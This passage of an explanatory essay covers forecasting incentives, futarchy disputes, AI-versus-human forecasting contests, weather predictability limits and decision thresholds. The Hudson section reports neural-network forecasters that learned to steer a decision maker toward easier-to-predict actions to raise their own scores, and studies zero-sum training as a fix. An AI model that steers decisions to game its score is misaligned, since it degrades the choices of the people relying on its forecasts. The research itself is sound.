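Their other solution stops rewarding the forecaster for making events easier to predict. It penalizes only the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance, which is the part of the expected Brier penalty that comes from an inaccurate forecast. You can estimate that squared gap from several outcomes of the same forecast.

Suppose a company forecasts a 50% chance that the comedy will sell out, then stages it in ten similar towns, and it sells out in six. The squared gap between 60% and 50% is 0.01. To allow for chance, the company subtracts 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 9, or about 0.027, which gives an estimated squared error of about −0.017. A single estimate can be negative, but on average the estimate equals the true squared error.

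Lying about the play that the company doesn't stage now neither helps nor hurts the forecaster. This method also can't grade a forecast about a one-time decision, because each estimate needs at least two outcomes.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and reward each according to how much her score beats the average of the others'. With two forecasters, each gets her own score minus her rival's, so the contest is zero-sum. If one steers the manager towards a play that is easier to predict, both scores improve equally and she gains nothing.

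The manager also needs a rule for handling disagreement among the forecasters. In Hudson's main version, the manager believes the more favourable forecast for each play, then stages the play that looks best. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true chances, then in every Nash equilibrium the manager stages the play that is really best, and they all forecast that play honestly.

For the theatre, the proof goes as follows.

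1. A forecaster who reports the true chances can't expect to lose, because no other report does better on average. The two payments add up to zero, so each forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose one forecaster gives the tragedy 60%, so the manager stages it. The other can forecast 25% without changing the manager's choice, and expects to win. So this can't be an equilibrium.
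3. Suppose instead that one forecaster gives the comedy only 20%. The other can forecast 50%, which gets the comedy staged, and expects to win by 0.09. This can't be an equilibrium either.

Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule can achieve this result unless it is zero-sum. The manager can average the forecasts if there are two forecasters and she ranks options by their expected value to her. With three or more, averaging can fail, because one honest forecaster may not outweigh several who understate the best option.

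The forecasters still have little reason to be accurate about plays the manager won't stage. She can get honest forecasts for more plays by choosing at random, but unlike Chen and colleagues' manager, she can leave out any play she considers unacceptable.

The assumption that all the forecasters know the true chances matters a great deal, because a forecaster who knows more than her rival can gain by lying. Suppose two forecasters know that the comedy has a 50% chance, but only one knows that a musical has a 48% chance, while her rival thinks it has a 30% chance. If she forecasts 51% for the musical, the manager stages it. Her squared error is 0.0009 and her rival's is 0.0324, so she expects to win by 0.0315. If she had been honest, the manager would have staged the comedy and she would have won nothing. She has steered the manager towards the play that her rival understands least, much as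 the expert steered the manager towards developer A.

Hudson tested the idea by training neural networks in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. During training, each network could learn from its influence on the decision maker's choice. Networks trained on their own scores became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action, but worse at predicting the outcomes of all eight actions. The decision maker's performance stopped improving early. With zero-sum training, accuracy across all the actions rose and the decision maker performed better.

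Zero-sum training also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it. The most effective version generated two different predictions from one network and made them compete. It worked faster than removing the incentive to steer, perhaps because it led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. The method therefore still worked when forecasters disagreed slightly, but two predictions from one network are unlikely to differ as much as those of two experts with separate sources.

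### When an accurate conditional forecast misleads

Even when a forecaster is honest and accurate, a conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a board approves a plan only if it receives good news about the economy, which happens half the time. The plan has an 80% chance of success after good news and a 40% chance after bad news, but the company would do better without the plan.

| | After good news | After bad news | Average |
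|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the plan | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of success without the plan | 90% | 50% | 70% |

The board approves the plan only after good news and rejects it only after bad news. Someone who forecasts before the news arrives should therefore put the chance of success at 80% if the board approves the plan and 50% if it rejects it. If the board imposed the plan whatever the news, the chance would be 60%. The plan lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points whether the news is good or bad, but comparing the 80% and 50% forecasts makes it seem to add 30 points.

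Statisticians write the first figure as *P*(success | approval) and the second as *P*(success | do(approval)). The two figures differ because the news affects both the decision and the result, which is called confounding. Boeken and colleagues exclude confounding from their basic model by assuming that nothing influences both the action and the outcome.

Asking for the causal figure doesn't solve the problem if the forecaster's pay depends on what happens after ordinary approvals. Her expected Brier penalty after those approvals is 0.16 if she says 80% and 0.20 if she says 60%, so she will say 80%. The board could instead ask for separate forecasts for good and bad news, which would show that the plan makes things worse in both cases. It could also toss a coin to decide whether to approve the plan, and grade the forecast only when the decision is made this way.

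### The dispute over futarchy

Both sides of the recent dispute accept this distinction. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson writes that decision makers want to know what each decision would cause, while decision markets estimate what will happen given each decision. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, had made the same point using an election as an example. The two sides disagree about whether a well-run market can avoid the problem.

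In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the market make the decision doesn't help. In the post's example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin that gives the same result on every flip, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is slightly better, but you should pay more for coin B, because if traders find out that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be flipped instead, and you will get your money back.

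Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this market and arranged to reveal coin B's type 24 hours before trading closed. Traders pushed coin B's price to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

This price would have misled anyone who acted on it early, but the rule still led to a good decision. By the time the market closed, traders knew which type coin B was. Choosing B if it was the heads version and A otherwise gives an 83.6% chance of heads, compared with 60% from always choosing A.

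Dynomight then described a version where the final decision can be bad too. Each day, a random draw has one chance in 30 of ending the market, one chance in 30 of revealing coin B's type, and otherwise does nothing. The market is as likely to end before the reveal as after it, and if it ends before, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price. A contract on coin B goes ahead in 79.5% of all cases and pays $1 in 59% of all cases, so it is worth about 74 cents. The organiser therefore flips the worse coin when the market ends before the reveal. The harm here is only one percentage point, but even if coin B had only a 43% chance of being the heads version, its contract would be worth just over 60 cents and the organiser would still choose it over coin A.

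Dynomight also proved that no payout formula can fix this while the rules refund bets on the option not chosen. Suppose two people disagree about the coin, but only about cases where the organiser would refund their bets. They would expect the same payments and make the same bids despite their disagreement. Chen and colleagues use much the same reasoning to prove that every action needs some chance of being chosen.

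Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He advises announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can hold a market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. In *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, he adds that if decision makers know nothing that the traders don't, both should estimate the effects of a decision in the same way.

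The Manifold article also considers the coin market artificial, and compares it to drawing unfair districts to show that elections are flawed. It reports another experiment, in which a decision market chose the moves in a series of rock-paper-scissors games and beat a human player 4–3. This is hardly evidence for futarchy, since a player choosing moves at random would win such a series half the time.

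*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's precautions fail because traders can create the bias themselves. Suppose someone proposes a huge bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe the market would approve such a waste only in good times, they will expect prosperity if the bull is approved. They will bid up the price for approval, which may get the bull built.

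Hanson has a reasonable answer if the market trades publicly until the last moment and a fixed rule turns prices into a decision. By then, traders can see everything that determines the decision, so they learn nothing new from an approval, which reduces confounding. But if they are nearly certain that the market will approve the bull, they are also nearly certain to get a refund on any bet about what happens if it doesn't. Nobody then has much reason to correct a mistaken price on those bets.

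Choosing at random could solve both problems, but whether it does depends on when bets pay out. Suppose the board with the plan tosses a coin in 5% of cases and otherwise follows the news. If bets pay out after every approval, the forecast given approval falls only from 80% to 79%. If bets pay out only when the board tossed a coin, the forecast is 60%, as it should be.

Paying out so rarely makes manipulation cheap. In an example from the "parasitic" essay, two firms compete for a government contract. In 1% of cases, the government picks a firm by tossing a coin and the bets pay out. In the other 99%, it refunds all bets and gives the contract to the firm with the higher market price 80% of the time. A bad firm that bids up its own price wins the contract this way in 79.2% of all cases, and its bets pay out in only 0.5%. It could afford to risk about 158 times what the contract is worth to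 it. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against it, since they would almost always get only a refund.

A government with many decisions to make could reduce this problem by opening a hundred markets at once and cancelling the bets in all but one, chosen at random. Traders could then use the same money in every market. But people could still submit proposals designed to exploit the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to make a worthless proposal look valuable, and concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals before anyone trades on them.

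## Judging how close real forecasters come

An honest forecast can still be too inaccurate to act on. To find out how good a forecaster is, you have to ask questions with definite answers and compare the results with other forecasters' results on the same questions.

### Writing a question that has an answer

Decision analysts use Ronald Howard's clairvoyant to put a price on information. The clairvoyant is also useful for Howard's clarity test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what you meant.

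"Will the bank get into trouble soon?" fails the test because the oracle would have to ask which bank, what counts as trouble and how soon. A better question is "Will the national deposit insurer announce, between 1 January and 31 March 2027, that it has taken control of this bank?", because everyone can agree on the answer in April.

The repaired question may still not be the one you care about. If a rival buys the bank the night before it would have failed, the answer to whether it failed is no. That answer is good enough for a depositor, who keeps her money, but a shareholder who loses everything needed a different question.

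One question in a forecasting contest run by the website Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement, known as an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before 15 March 2026. The question names the form, the agency and the deadline, but a clairvoyant might still ask whether a confidential draft qualifies, which is why such questions come with detailed rules about what counts.

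AI systems may need help writing forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes trials in which AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data or left it unclear what would count as a yes. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in pointing this out.

### What a score means

The Brier score averages squared errors, and few people have a feel for a squared probability. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, convert it to a scale on which higher is better:

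Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score).

Someone who always says 50% gets 50, and an oracle that is never wrong gets 100.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses this index for ForecastBench, a contest in which people and AI systems forecast real events. The human benchmark comes from superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with exceptional forecasting records. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores as of autumn 2026. The last two columns of the table translate these scores.

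| Forecaster | Brier Index | Average squared error | Wrong about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 | 0.25 | 1 question in 2 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 | 1 in 6 |
| Best specialised AI | 68.8 | 0.097 | 1 in 9 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 | 1 in 9 |
| Infallible oracle | 100 | 0 | None |

The last column is based on a hypothetical forecaster who is perfectly calibrated and equally confident on every question. If she always says either 89% or 11%, she favors the wrong outcome on about one question in nine, and her index is about 69. Large language models with no special preparation score just over 61, slightly below ordinary people.

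The index is different from the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. A forecaster who gives a 51% chance to everything that happens and a 49% chance to everything that doesn't favors the correct outcome every time, but scores only 51.

Harford thinks ordinary people and ordinary language models are much closer to dart-throwing chimps than to perfection, and on this index they are. By squared error, however, ordinary people are almost halfway from guessing to perfection, and superforecasters are more than halfway. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. A score therefore means little until you know how someone else did on the same questions.

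The index is also a poor basis for paying forecasters, because it can reward them for overstating their confidence. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute later conceded that it isn't. On a single question with a true chance of 70%, an honest forecaster's index averages 58, while one who claims to be certain averages 70. Rewarding people by the Brier score and using the index only to describe the results is safer.

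### Teams, markets and AI systems

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are about published data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of these questions was whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was ahead of the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

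This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two sides didn't answer the same questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute adjusts the scores for how hard each set of questions was, which can move a score by several points. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

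Metaculus's FutureEval contest gives a fairer comparison because a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, the teams shared 99 questions, all of which resolved within a few months. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

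For a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead over the bots is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the bots gave it. If the professionals gave it 61% and the bots gave it 50%, the lead is about 20 points, which was the average in spring 2025. The average was down to 1.25 points by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports 0.26 points for the summer round. A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to the professionals giving the actual outcome 50.13% when the bots give it 50%.

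The summer result is a statistical tie, which doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. In spring, the margin of error ranged from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. The best individual professionals still did better than the best bots, and in the summer four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot.

Combining forecasts helps only if the forecasters are good. In spring, the top bot alone was 4.5 points behind the professionals, while teams of two to ten leading bots were about 2 points behind. But in summer a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind.

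In September 2026 an AI system also won the Metaculus Cup, which people and bots can both enter. No AI had won it before (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). A month earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had cautioned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

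Prediction markets are a tougher standard than either group. Dominus tested 527 sets of ForecastBench forecasts against market prices on the day the forecasts were due. The market was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and none was demonstrably more accurate than the market once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters' average squared error was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, but 57 questions are too few to be sure of the difference.

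The forecasters had also seen a market price that was ten days old when the forecasts were due. Without this price, ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. With it they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. So a good score on these questions may mostly reflect the accuracy of the market price. Before paying for a forecast, it makes sense to check whether there is an active market on the same question, and to ask the seller for evidence that their forecasts are more accurate than the market's.

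### What the contests leave out

Most of this evidence concerns questions that resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench includes some that run for ten years, but nobody can grade those yet. Many of the rest are nearly settled before anyone forecasts them. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

We can't learn much from contests about how well people forecast rare events either. Suppose the chance of a disaster this year is 0.1%, and a forecaster says 1%. Her estimate is ten times too high, but the error adds only 0.00008 to her expected Brier penalty. You would need thousands of similar cases to notice the mistake, and no such records exist for nuclear war or a new kind of pandemic.

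A good record in one field may not carry over to another. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions in a tournament about long-term risks that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top forecasters, human and AI, underestimated it again in the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. Repeated errors in the same direction show poor calibration, though a single surprise at 5% would not.

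Decision makers often need conditional forecasts, which are harder to test. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and that the institute was building a new test around the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real election. It is unclear how far skill at the game carries over to real policy.

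Finally, the contests choose events that their forecasts are unlikely to affect. Tesla won't deliver more cars because a bot in a tournament predicts it will. A forecaster who does well there has shown skill at predicting outcomes that don't depend on her forecast, but she may do badly when her forecast about a bank is on the front page and its depositors are reading it.

### Why better forecasters don't approach certainty

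Even weather forecasting has a limit, though it has had better data and faster feedback than almost any other kind of forecasting, and its forecasts don't affect the weather.

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that rounded one number from 0.506127 to 0.506. By the second simulated month, the new run looked nothing like the old one. Lorenz later argued that there may be a limit to how far ahead forecasters can predict, however precisely they measure, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. If errors always doubled at the same rate, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked by measuring precisely enough.

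Suppose an error in features 500 kilometres across takes four days to spoil the forecast for features twice as large, and that halving the features' size halves that time. Measuring the 500-kilometre features perfectly gains four days, measuring those half as large gains two more, and halving the size again gains one more. The total approaches eight days but never passes it, however finely you measure.

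The usual estimate of this limit for day-to-day weather in the real atmosphere outside the tropics is about two weeks. Forecasts today are useful to about ten days. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2019 that cutting the errors in the starting data to a tenth of their size would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. Forecasts of averages, such as whether a season will be warmer than normal, can reach further ahead.

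Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim challenged the two-week limit in 2025. They adjusted the starting data for GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts matched the later weather. The adjusted forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days, but nobody could make those adjustments in advance, because they require knowing the later weather. Tobias Selz and George Craig had earlier found that another AI model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, so such models may make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

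Forecasters deal with the limit by giving probabilities. They run a model many times from slightly different starting points, and if it rains in 35 of 50 runs, they put the chance of rain at about 70%. AI has made these forecasts more accurate and much faster to produce. Google DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and lead time, and it produced a 15-day forecast in eight minutes. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs that conventional system, began issuing its own AI forecasts of this kind in July 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

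A calibrated forecast might put the chance of rain the day after tomorrow at 95%. For a day three weeks away, the same system's forecast should be close to how often it rains at that time of year. A better model can forecast further ahead before its probabilities approach that average, but even the best forecasters can't justify a confident yes or no about rain three weeks from now.

### Acting on an imperfect forecast

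You can act sensibly on a probability if you know how much you would lose from each kind of mistake. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, taking it leaves you better off on average when the chance of the loss is above *C*/*L*.

The town with the flood barrier would pay $4 million to prevent $10 million of damage, so its threshold is 40%. It should build after a forecast of 45% but not after one of 30%. If the barrier stopped only four fifths of the damage, it would save $8 million, and the threshold would rise to 50%.

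Accuracy matters most near the threshold. If the forecast is 10% and the true chance is 25%, the town still makes the right choice. If the forecast is 35% and the true chance is 45%, the town wrongly leaves the barrier in storage, at an average cost of $4.5 million instead of $4 million.

Very low thresholds are more of a problem. Suppose moving a hospital's patients costs $100,000 and would prevent $50 million of harm if a dam burst. The hospital should move them if the chance of a burst is above 0.2%. Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% lead to opposite decisions, although the two forecasters would score almost the same in a contest. In such cases it is better to ask how the forecaster arrived at the figure, and to lean towards caution if the reasoning is weak.

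If the precaution changes the chance of the event, you need one forecast with the precaution and one without. Suppose a dam operator can pay $1 million to cut the chance of a flood that would do $20 million in damage from 12% to 4%. This prevents an average of $1.6 million in damage (8% of $20 million), so it is worth doing.

Keeping your own record of how the forecasts turn out also helps you judge them. For each forecast, the record should include the exact question, the date, the probability, what you did and what happened. What you did matters because a precaution that works can make a good forecast look wrong, as the nurses' home visits did for the hospital's model.

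A short record is weak evidence of how well calibrated a forecaster is. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, the expected number that happen is 14, but any number from 10 to 18 would be unremarkable. With 100 such forecasts the normal range is about 61 to 79, which is narrow enough to expose a forecaster whose 70% events actually have a 50% chance. It also helps to score a simple alternative on the same events, such as the market price or how often similar events happened in the past, because a forecaster who doesn't beat it isn't worth paying.

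Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast, you need a plan for the less likely outcome. Suppose the town hears a 30% forecast every winter for five years and never builds the barrier. That choice minimises its average cost, but there is a 47% chance that it will suffer at least two floods, which would cost it $20 million or more. If it couldn't survive that loss, average cost is the wrong thing to minimise, and it should buy insurance or build at a lower probability.

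The plan should also say what would change the decision. De Neufville argues that a single probability is hard to use because decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so. The town could ask its forecaster which early signs would push the chance above 40%, such as a full reservoir upstream in December, and keep a crew ready to put the barrier up if those signs appear.
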